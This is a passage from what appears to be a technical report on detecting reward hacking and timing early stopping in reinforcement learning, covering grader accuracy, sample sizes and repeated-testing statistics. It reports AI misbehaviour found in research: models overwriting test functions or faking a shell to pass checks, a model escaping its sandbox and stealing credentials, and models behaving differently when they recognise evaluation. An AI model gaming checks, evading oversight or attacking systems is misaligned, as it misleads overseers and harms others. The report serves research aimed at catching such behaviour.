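A more accurate grader helps too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o mini as the grader and then, with the same settings, with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent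 in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and calculated the weighted share that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because they exclude any criterion that even one judge accepted.

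The weak grader made mostly the same kinds of mistakes throughout training, in roughly constant proportions. It gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only implied a claim, or made a related but different point. This fits a gradual decline in which the model exploits the same weaknesses more and more often.

The two medical models were also evaluated on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. If optimization distance grew in proportion to steps, the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues would predict a loss of 57 percent of the gain at 2.25 times the peak distance. The measured loss was smaller, but this is a weak test of the formula because the run included a KL penalty, which may have slowed the model's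 movement, and a drop of about 0.015 is small for a test of 1,000 prompts.

Stopping late lowered the panel's scores even less. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the medical rubrics with the weak grader. The checkpoint with the highest proxy reward came at or near the end of each run, and its panel score was only 0.45 to 1.81 percent below the run's highest. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model, at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter model and at step 400, the last checkpoint, for the 32-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, stopping late mainly wasted computing time, since the steps after the peak took up about 11 of the run's 24 GPU-days.

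When scores decline slowly, checking every 20 steps gives many chances to stop but little evidence at each check. Yang and colleagues' largest medical model lost about 3 points over 18 checks. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points and each check uses 1,000 new prompts, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A steady decline at the medical model's rate would then take about 16 checks, or 320 steps, to reach two standard errors. The science decline was more than a point per check, so even with 368 prompts it would reach two standard errors by the fifth check. Grading the same prompts each time, as Yang and colleagues did, reduces the noise and shortens both delays.

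### Sudden switches when a model finds an exploit

A model trained on tests can sometimes interfere with the tests. Wang and colleagues class this separately from exploiting a judge's blind spots. The difference matters for timing because a longer or better-formatted answer might gain a few points from a judge, whereas one act of tampering can earn full reward on every problem.

Qwen3-4B learned to tamper with its tests when trained on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. As in the environment of Deng and colleagues, the model's own code could replace the function that tested it, here named run_tests(). The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it. Before training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every observed run, within about 80 to 100 steps, wrong solutions that passed this way outnumbered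 correct ones. After 200 steps, the model replaced the function to pass wrong solutions on 79 percent of evaluation problems. On another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function.

Checking every 20 steps would give little warning of a hack that spreads this quickly. Suppose the odds that an answer contains the hack grew at a constant rate, so that its share of answers rose from 0.09 percent to one half over 90 steps. The odds would then multiply by almost five between checks. A check 40 steps before the hack reached half of answers would find it in about 4 percent of them, and one 20 steps before would find it in about 17 percent. Real growth may well start more slowly and finish faster, because training can reinforce a hack only when the model produces one. At the initial rate, a batch of 256 answers would contain a hack only about once every four steps.

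A developer checking every 20 steps should therefore expect one or two useful warnings, and might get none. A gold evaluation that measures only correct solutions could detect the change even later, because the number of correct solutions doesn't fall if the first hacks replace answers that would have failed anyway. Counting attempts to replace the test function would reveal the change sooner, but only if someone had anticipated that exploit.

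Exploits are hard to anticipate. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov built an environment whose problems used different kinds of tests, hoping that no single trick would work on all of them. GPT-OSS-120B found one that did, replacing bash, the program that ran the test commands, with a dummy that always reported success. The trick did not become dominant during the run, though they think it might have with longer training.

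### Runs with no measured decline

Some imperfect proxies do no visible harm before a run ends. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven attempts to make a 0.5-billion-parameter model hack a flawed score for the word-guessing game Wordle. Later versions of the score gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. Several runs still improved the model's play, and one raised the share of games it solved from 57.5 percent to 68 percent.

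At first the exploit offered too little extra reward, because collecting misplaced letters scored only 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing well. When the score added up credit over all turns instead of averaging it, dragging out a game scored about 1.2 points more than a quick win. The model then began to exploit the score partway through training but had stopped by the final checkpoint, and removing the KL penalty did not make the exploitation last. This evidence is limited to a single run of each version on a very small model, but a rule that ended training at the first sign of hacking would have stopped a run that later recovered.

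Larger models also sometimes fail to learn to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most runs, although one later stopped. When the team instead taught the models about the loopholes through synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did, in two runs each. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports unexpected difficulty getting Qwen3 models to hack, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen3-4B may have learned to hack the LeetCode problems so reliably because one trick worked on all of them.

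In a run with no decline, frequent checks only add chances of a false stop. A 600-step run checked every 20 steps is checked 30 times, and an unlucky sample at any check might end the run.

The measured gold reward may also miss a real decline. The strong-grader medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues looked healthy on both the panel's rubric scores and HealthBench, where it reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. The three panel models then compared the final checkpoint with the starting model. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the final checkpoint on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent.

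On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual accuracy. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, so it was not an independent check on this weakness. Because the comparison covered only the first and last checkpoints, quality may have peaked in between or fallen from the start. Checking the rubric scores more often would not have shown which had happened.

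### Closeness to the starting model

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution in earlier training can make later hacking worse. This would matter to a developer who keeps the model close to a cautious starting point because gold evaluations can be late or blind. They first trained Qwen3-14B on fixed preference data with DPO, using three strengths of the constraint that holds the model near its original state. They then trained each version online against three small reward models and measured true performance by accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. They measured damage by adding up the periods in which proxy reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy. The total was 31.1 for the loosest constraint, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the tightest.

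The evidence is weak. With three settings, chance would produce this ordering one time in six. Settings with a stronger earlier constraint also had a larger penalty for moving during online training, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. For most of training, proxy reward was behind accuracy on the team's own measure, and the damage score excludes those periods. Sahoo and colleagues give no accuracy figures that would show whether true performance fell.

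Their explanation is doubtful too. They suggest that a tighter constraint narrows the range of answers the model gives, making it easier to exploit. But the three versions had almost the same entropy, a measure of that range, and the mathematical argument in their appendix implies that a tighter constraint should increase entropy.

Other experiments give better reasons not to rely on closeness to the starting model. Golechha and colleagues tried KL penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 in runs where the loopholes were described, and the models learned to hack under most of these settings. In their 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the higher penalty also made the written reasoning less likely to mention the hack, which would hinder anyone monitoring it. Accuracy can also fall before a model has moved far from its starting point, as it did for the legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward*. In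 the Wordle experiment, by contrast, removing the penalty did not produce lasting hacking.

A distance limit can still be a backstop if the developer has calibrated it with gold evaluations for the same starting model and proxy. A limit that worked for one starting model may be too loose for another, even if the second was trained more cautiously.

### When hacking spreads to other behavior

The loss of gold reward may understate the harm from stopping late, because a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may start misbehaving elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues recount that Anthropic researchers reported this effect in November 2025, in models that learned to exploit the company's own coding environments. The misbehavior included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, according to Yudelson and Ivanov. The models had learned about the exploits beforehand, from prompts or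 synthetic documents.

Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues found that one of their small Olmo models framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials on one test, but it scored low on most other tests. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and the larger Kimi K2.5 without telling them about any exploits. Both models learned to hack and also did so in some unfamiliar environments, but they showed almost no misbehavior unrelated to earning a score. Nearly all the training tasks involved software, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have changed the result.

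In the most severe case, reported in Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to obtain an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorized attack. The trained model appeared well behaved where no grader was apparent and misbehavior offered no reward. This may partly reconcile the findings, since Yudelson and Ivanov also saw more reward-seeking in tasks with an obvious score and almost no change elsewhere.

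Qi and colleagues deliberately exposed their model to far more hackable tasks than a careful developer would, so their result does not establish how much hacking is dangerous. But some of the underlying tendency already appears in ordinary development. OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly, without special prompting, about what their grader will reward.

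Developers cannot count on catching the wider problem after training. Qi and colleagues found their model's misalignment very hard to spot with normal behavioral evaluations. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe, though it could not identify a single root cause.

Hacking may also spread to wider misbehavior quickly. Golechha and colleagues usually tested for wider misbehavior at a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, and in some runs they already found it. A developer who discovers a sudden switch to hacking therefore has reason to roll back to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared, even if a later one has a higher gold score.

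## Measuring true quality on held-out prompts

People, a stronger model or a hidden test suite can grade the answers in a gold evaluation. A stopping rule uses these scores, so unsuitable prompts, a biased grader or too small a sample can each cause a run to stop at the wrong time.

### Prompts and reference points

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. For a training run, that population should be the prompts the model will receive in use. If a medical assistant will mostly answer worried parents, its scores on exam questions could keep rising after its answers to parents start getting worse. The developer also has to exclude prompts that appear in the training data, as Yang and colleagues did when they cut the ResearchQA validation set to 368 prompts.

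A grader can score each answer separately or choose between two answers to the same prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that separate scores may miss subtle differences and are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons if the judge model changes. If a provider updated the judge during a run, the shift in scores could be mistaken for a change in the model being trained. The number of comparisons grows quickly when every model is compared with every other, but a training run needs only one set each time quality is measured, between the new checkpoint and the reference checkpoint.

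Once training has improved on the starting model, a good recent checkpoint is a better reference. Suppose quality slips between two checkpoints, so that raters prefer the earlier one's answers 53 percent of the time. If the earlier checkpoint beats the starting model 95 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the later one's win rate against the starting model at about 94.4 percent. That 0.6-point drop is much harder to detect than the 3-point departure from an even split when the two checkpoints are compared directly.

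### Who or what should judge

| Grader | Cost | Main biases | Independence from the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Highest | Personal standards; errors they cannot spot | High, unless the proxy learned from the same raters |
| Stronger model judge | Moderate | Length, formatting, its own style | Partial |
| Panel of model judges | Sum of its members' costs | Biases that the members share | Better than one judge, but still partial |
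| Hidden tests | Low once written | Blind to anything the tests leave out | High only if they differ from the training tests |

*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, argues for using human experts on open-ended tasks but acknowledges that a new group of experts would produce different numbers. An organization also loses access to its original experts over time. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that when evaluations run continuously during training, manual grading is slow and disagreement between raters also makes results hard to reproduce. A developer can limit the inconsistency by hiring raters for the whole run and mixing the reference checkpoint's answers, unlabeled, into each batch.

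Model judges are cheaper than human raters, but they often disagree with them. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68 percent of chatbot comparisons. People also disagree with each other, so no judge could reach 100 percent. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), model judges tend to favor their own outputs, longer answers and answers with lists, and the order of the choices affects their judgments. Showing each pair in both orders largely removes the order effect. The other biases are harder to remove, and some favor habits that training against a proxy encourages.

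A judge's errors can also lean in one direction, which agreement rates alone would not reveal. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training graders with their panel, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited 19.8 percent of science criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4 percent, a net overstatement of about 15 points, compared with about 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against human graders on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. That is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks.

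Hidden tests don't rely on subjective judgment. They work well for code and mathematics, provided they run where the model's own code cannot alter them. They can still mislead if they have the same gaps as the training tests. If an answer checker accepts only one format, a model that merely learns the format will seem to have improved at mathematics.

### How many answers are enough

In the running example, where scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 1,000 scored answers has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The difference between two checkpoints, each scored on its own 1,000 prompts, has a standard error of √(2/1,000), or about 0.045. Compared with the checkpoint at d = 4, gold reward is lower by less than one standard error of that difference at d = 6, by 2.6 standard errors at d = 7, and by 4.9 at d = 8.

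To plan an evaluation, the developer works backward from the smallest fall worth detecting. If that fall is δ, and V is the variance of the difference between the two checkpoints' scores per prompt, the required number of prompts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 percent test, which wrongly signals a fall 2.5 percent of the time and a rise equally often. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. With separate samples, V is 1 + 1 = 2.

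If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, prompt difficulty shifts both scores in the same direction, so much of the variation cancels in the difference. If the scores have correlation ρ across prompts, V falls to 2(1 − ρ).

| Checkpoint compared with d = 4 | Fall in gold reward | Answers per checkpoint, separate prompts | Answers per checkpoint, same prompts, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 6 | 0.041 | 9,300 | 4,700 |
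| d = 7 | 0.115 | 1,200 | 590 |
| d = 8 | 0.218 | 330 | 165 |

Detecting the fall at d = 6 takes thousands of scores and saves about 5 percent of the peak gain, so paying human raters to do it would rarely be worthwhile. Detecting it at d = 7 takes about an eighth as many scores.

Successive checkpoints are versions of the same model, so their scores may correlate more strongly than 0.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Wang that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful. Reusing the prompts also has drawbacks when the developer checks repeatedly.

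Miller's planning example overstates the sample needed. For two models with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. Those assumptions give V = 1/12, not the paper's 1/9, so 727 questions are enough. The higher figure would be right for a correlation of one third.

Win rates can require large samples too. Suppose two checkpoints have true win rates of 60 and 57 percent against the same reference. A win-or-loss result has variance p(1 − p), so if the checkpoints are tested on separate prompts, V = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.485. Telling them apart then takes roughly 4,200 comparisons per checkpoint, or about 8,500 in total. If they are tested on the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, each checkpoint needs about 2,100.

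Judging the two checkpoints directly against each other takes even fewer comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, win rates of 60 and 57 percent against a common opponent imply that the first checkpoint would win about 53.1 percent of direct comparisons. Distinguishing that rate from an even split takes about 2,100 comparisons in total.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces noise, but only the part that comes from variation in the model's answers. Miller works through a case with right-or-wrong scores and prompt difficulty spread evenly. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of prompts cuts it by half. When each grade is expensive, it is therefore better to add new prompts than to sample more answers to each one.

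### Related prompts and disagreeing raters

The formulas above assume independent prompts, but many evaluations contain groups of related ones. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the full benchmark gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent questions would.

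A developer who writes five variants of each of 200 prompts has the same problem. If scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for 1,000 independent prompts, and the standard error in the running example rises from 0.032 to 0.055. When comparing checkpoints on the same prompts, the developer should apply this adjustment to the score differences, because difficulty that affects both checkpoints equally cancels out.

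Unreported noise can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing model evaluations, states that repeating an evaluation on the same model can change its score by more than the published difference between competing models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60 percent too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a fall of two reported standard errors is only one true standard error. A rule designed to stop falsely 2.5 percent of the time would then do so about 16 percent of the time.

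Rater disagreement adds another kind of noise. Suppose careful raters would give the two checkpoints win rates of 60 and 57 percent, but each actual rater picks the wrong answer at random 20 percent of the time. Two such raters would agree on 68 percent of comparisons. Their mistakes pull the measured win rates toward one half, to 56.0 and 54.2 percent, which raises the number of comparisons needed per checkpoint from 4,200 to about 12,000. Taking a majority vote of three raters would reduce this to about 6,800 comparisons but require about 20,000 ratings, so collecting one rating on each of many prompts is more efficient if prompts are plentiful.

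Adding prompts does not reduce the error caused by a few raters differing in strictness. Suppose 10 raters score 1,000 answers from one checkpoint, another 10 score the other checkpoint, and raters' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. This variation raises the standard error of the difference in mean score from 0.045 to about 0.10. Having the same raters score both checkpoints, without knowing which is which, cancels constant differences in strictness.

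### Correcting a cheap judge with human labels

A developer with a model judge and some money for human raters can combine the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general method for doing this. The judge scores a large number N of answers without human labels, and both the judge and human raters score a smaller number n. The estimate of the true average is

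θ̂ = (average judge score on the N answers) − (average of judge score minus human score on the n answers)

For example, if the judge's average is 0.95 on the large set and it overrates the answers in the small set by 0.10 on average, the estimate is 0.85. The judge can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, as long as the small set is a random sample of the same checkpoint's answers. The variance is

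Var(judge score) / N + Var(judge score − human score) / n

When N is large, the precision depends mainly on how consistently the judge's scores track the human ones. A judge that is always too generous by 0.10 is very useful. A judge that is right on average but erratic may be worse than none, because subtracting its errors adds noise. Dorner and colleagues describe a tuned version that avoids this by taking a weighted average of θ̂ and the ordinary human average. The weight on θ̂ is

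λ = Cov(judge, human) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

In the running example, suppose people score 1,000 answers, the judge scores those and 10,000 others, and both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the human scores alone has a standard error of 0.032.

| Correlation between judge and human scores | Standard error, untuned | Standard error, tuned | Human scores needed for the tuned precision |
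|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 1,090 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 1,800 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 3,800 |

Even with unlimited judge scores, the method can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between judge and human scores. Multiplying that number by ten would require a correlation of about 0.95. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method can do better with the same random samples. They also showed that the multiplier is at most two when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task.

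In their tests on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the saving from right-or-wrong judge scores stayed below twofold except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The saving grew somewhat when the judge could express its confidence. For preferences, GPT-5.2 would save even less, since it agrees with people 68 percent of the time. If we ignore ties and assume each side wins half the time, that agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of at most 15 percent.

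The limit is less severe when a developer is training a small model and can use a much stronger judge, or when checking an answer is easier than producing it. It matters most for frontier models, since a stronger judge may not exist.

Each checkpoint needs its own human labels, because the judge's error rates can change during training and a correction measured at one checkpoint may be wrong at another. Suppose that at the reference checkpoint the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones. If 60 percent of answers are correct, it accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66 percent of all answers. Later in training, only 55 percent of answers are correct, but the wrong answers have become more persuasive and the judge rejects only 60 percent of them. It now accepts 67.5 percent of all answers, so the raw score rises. Correcting that score with the old error rates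 gives an accuracy of 62.5 percent, an apparent gain of 2.5 points, although accuracy actually fell by 5 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind between two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that reused one model's error rates for the other put it 33 points behind. The tuned prediction-powered estimate, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other more than these two models do, but reinforcement learning also pushes answers toward whatever a grader misjudges, so Fiedler's warning probably applies to them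 too.

### When the gold measure is itself a proxy

A gold evaluation is also an imperfect score. Even with prediction-powered inference, the human raters may reward confidence or length. A stopping rule depends on changes in the score rather than its level, so a constant bias does not move the curve's peak, but a bias that changes along with the model can.

Suppose that in the running example training makes answers longer, and the gold judge's bias toward length makes it overrate the model by an extra 0.05 for each unit of distance. The measured curve becomes d(0.55 − 0.2 ln d), and its peak moves from 4.48 to 5.75. Stopping there would still keep 96 percent of the true peak gain, because the true curve is flat near its peak. With a drift of 0.10 per unit, the measured peak moves to 7.39, where only 82 percent of the true peak gain is left. By d = 8, the true gain would be a quarter below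 its peak, but the measured score would have barely dipped. If the judge instead underrated the model by an extra 0.05 per unit, the measured peak would be at 3.49, and stopping there would lose about 3 percent of the true peak gain.

A judge's scores can also fall while the model is still improving, once the model is better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions where a model judge supplies the answer key and every evaluated model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. Any additional correct answers are then on questions the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks them as errors and ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. Real models do not fit the assumption perfectly, but using Llama 3 70B's MMLU answers, which were 79 percent accurate, as the answer key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten leading models.

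A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank checkpoints in the wrong order. If it agrees with the true labels 95 percent of the time, it can overrate one checkpoint by 5 points and underrate another by 5, which is enough to hide a fall of almost 10 points. To guarantee the right order for two checkpoints 3 points apart, the judge would need agreement above 98.5 percent on both.

The gold judge's bias usually grows through weaknesses it shares with the proxy. This is the main reason to choose a judge from a different model family than both the proxy and the model in training. A panel of judges from several families helps further if its members make different mistakes, but not if they all follow the same flawed rubrics, as in the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues. It is therefore also useful to grade a sample of answers both with and without a rubric.

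Periodic human audits test for drift directly by measuring the judge's average error at different checkpoints. In the running example, where judge and human scores have a correlation of 0.7, detecting a change of 0.1 in the judge's bias takes about 940 human scores at each of two checkpoints. Detecting an equal change in quality from human scores alone would take about 1,600 at each. A small audit can detect only large drift, so it should compare checkpoints that are far apart. The raters should include people who can verify the facts in an answer.

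### Models that recognize an evaluation

Even a perfect judge can measure only the answers the model gives during the evaluation. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this may lead it to behave differently than in ordinary use. A constant effect would shift the gold curve, as a constant judge bias would. If awareness or its effect on behavior grows during training, the measured curve could keep rising after quality in ordinary use has started to fall.

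Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives some reason for concern, because it reports that grader awareness, the model's awareness that its work will be graded, increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. This awareness may have only a small effect on ordinary quality scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated more often than earlier models did that it was being tested, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

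The effects are clearest in safety tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some test scenarios. Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not report full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested and the company did not trust the results to represent real situations.

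Counting such statements gives only a lower bound. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for awareness inside six open models with a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. Given one benchmark prompt and one real user's prompt, the probe identified which was which more than 70 percent of the time at the best layer of every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet at most 6.1 percent of any model's answers contained even weak verbal signs of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers those would be.

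Benchmark questions differ from user conversations in subject and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences rather than whether the model recognizes a test. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal signal in the two Olmo models strengthened during supervised training and then stayed stable through later stages. This is mildly reassuring for a stopping rule, because the rule compares checkpoints from a later stage, but it conflicts with the growth in grader awareness that Anthropic observed.

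A developer can reduce the risk by drawing gold prompts from real conversations, with permission, and removing cues such as scoring instructions. But a developer who disguises every evaluation could miss some misbehavior, because a reward-seeking model like the one Qi and colleagues trained may misbehave only when it expects to be graded. Some gold prompts should therefore look like ordinary use and others like the training tasks, with a separate score for each group. If the two scores start to diverge during training, the developer has reason to examine the answers, even if the average score is still rising.

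## Errors that come from checking repeatedly

A developer with good prompts, an accurate judge and a large sample can still end a healthy run by checking it too often. Suppose each check has a 5 percent chance of signaling a change when nothing has changed. Two independent checks both avoid this error 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of the time. For K independent checks, the chance of at least one false signal is

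1 − (1 − 0.05)^K

which comes to 23 percent for five checks and 40 percent for ten.

### Repeated looks at one run

Clinical trials have a milder version of this problem. Each interim analysis includes all the patients from earlier analyses as well as the new ones, so successive results tend to agree and each extra look adds less risk. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classical calculations for accumulating data in 1969. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a combined error rate of 14 percent after five looks at the 5 percent level, 19 percent after ten and 37 percent after 100. A false signal is certain if the looks continue without limit.

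Many investigators did not allow for the errors that repeated checking causes. Of the 40 cancer trials in Pocock's survey, 33 had analyzed results while the trial was in progress. Investigators answered a question about stopping rules for 38 of the trials, and 22 of those had none. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson urged trial organizers to fix the number and timing of looks at the data in advance, and showed that testing at the 1.07 percent level on each of ten looks gives a combined error rate of 5 percent.

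In a training run, the error rate depends on what the developer reuses between looks. The table assumes that every checkpoint is as good as the reference checkpoint and that each look uses a two-sided 5 percent test.

| Number of looks | Accumulating data, as in a trial | New prompts, one stored reference score | New prompts for both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 9% | 10% |
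| 5 | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 29% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 42% | 64% |

If the developer scores both the new checkpoint and the reference on new prompts at every look, the looks are independent and the last column applies. Scoring the reference only once takes less compute, but if its score is too high by chance, every later checkpoint will seem worse by comparison. This shared error gives the looks a correlation of 0.5, so the middle column applies.

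A run that reuses prompts is more like a trial with accumulating data. Neighboring checkpoints answer the same prompts in similar ways, so a set of prompts that happens to favor the reference will probably favor it at several looks in a row. If the later checkpoints resembled each other no more than they resembled the reference, the correlation between looks would again be 0.5. They usually resemble each other more, which raises the correlation and brings the error rate below the values in the middle column. But later looks provide little confirmation, because a fall that persists for three looks on the same 1,000 prompts may be one sampling error measured three times.

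A stopping rule normally reacts only to falls in the score, which make up half of the false signals. If the rule ends the run when a checkpoint scores 1.96 standard errors below the reference, the chance of a false stop is 2.5 percent for one check, 12 percent over five independent checks, 22 percent over ten, and 53 percent over 30, the number in a 600-step run checked every 20 steps. These figures assume that gold reward stays level. The risk is lower while gold reward is still rising, but gold reward is nearly level around its peak, where the developer most needs the rule to work.

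### Several measures and parallel runs

Monitoring several quality measures increases the number of tests. Suppose a rule stops the run when any of four independent measures falls by 1.96 standard errors. Ten independent looks then involve 40 tests, and the probability of a false stop is 64 percent. Five runs monitored this way would involve 200 tests and, if monitoring continued after each signal, an average of five false signals in total. In practice, measures such as accuracy and completeness often rise and fall together. This correlation makes a run less likely to have any false signal, but the average number of false signals stays the same because they cluster.

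Cancer trials also have several measures, such as tumor shrinkage, survival and toxicity. Pocock suggests making one of them primary and using the others as an informal check on whether the results are consistent. A developer could likewise base the stopping rule on one gold measure and read the model's answers if any of the others falls. This keeps the error rate down, but it relies on people to act when the harm appears only in a secondary measure.

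The formal alternative is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false signal in a set of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It works however the tests are correlated, but it makes real declines harder to detect. With 20 tests and a permitted family-wise error rate of 2.5 percent, each test is allowed 0.125 percent, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. In the running example, with 1,000 new answers from each checkpoint, this cuts the chance of detecting the decline at d = 7 from 73 to 33 percent.

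A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of signals that are false. Suppose a developer tests 20 parallel runs for a decline and calculates a p-value for each, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the run has not declined. The four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. A Bonferroni correction at the 5 percent level requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so the developer stops only one run. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the false discovery rate, compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075 and so on. The developer then stops every run up to the last one whose p-value meets its threshold, here all four. If the runs are independent, at most 5 percent of the stops will be false on average.

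Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable when testing for quality declines in parallel runs, because a false stop affects only one run and the developer can resume it. It is not strict enough for deciding which checkpoints are safe to release. At a rate of 5 percent, a developer who certified 100 checkpoints could expect as many as five to be unsafe, and one might be enough to cause serious harm. Certifying safety therefore requires controlling the family-wise error rate.

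Safety alarms during a run need different treatment, because missing a real decline in safety is usually worse than stopping for a false alarm. If a safety measure shares one allowance for false alarms with 19 quality measures, each added quality measure makes the safety alarm less sensitive. The developer can avoid this by giving the safety measure its own allowance, for instance 2.5 percent, and dividing another 2.5 percent among the quality measures. The total chance of a false stop at a single check is then still at most 5 percent.

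### Keeping the best-looking checkpoint

Choosing a checkpoint by its score introduces a bias even if each score is unbiased, because the highest score probably reflects luck as well as quality. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the developer scores each on its own prompts, the top score exceeds the true quality by an average of 1.54 standard errors. The excess is 0.56 standard errors with two checkpoints and 2.04 with 30. In the running example, with 1,000 answers per checkpoint, the standard error is 0.032, so the excess with ten checkpoints is about 0.049, slightly more than the true drop in gold reward between the peak and d = 6.

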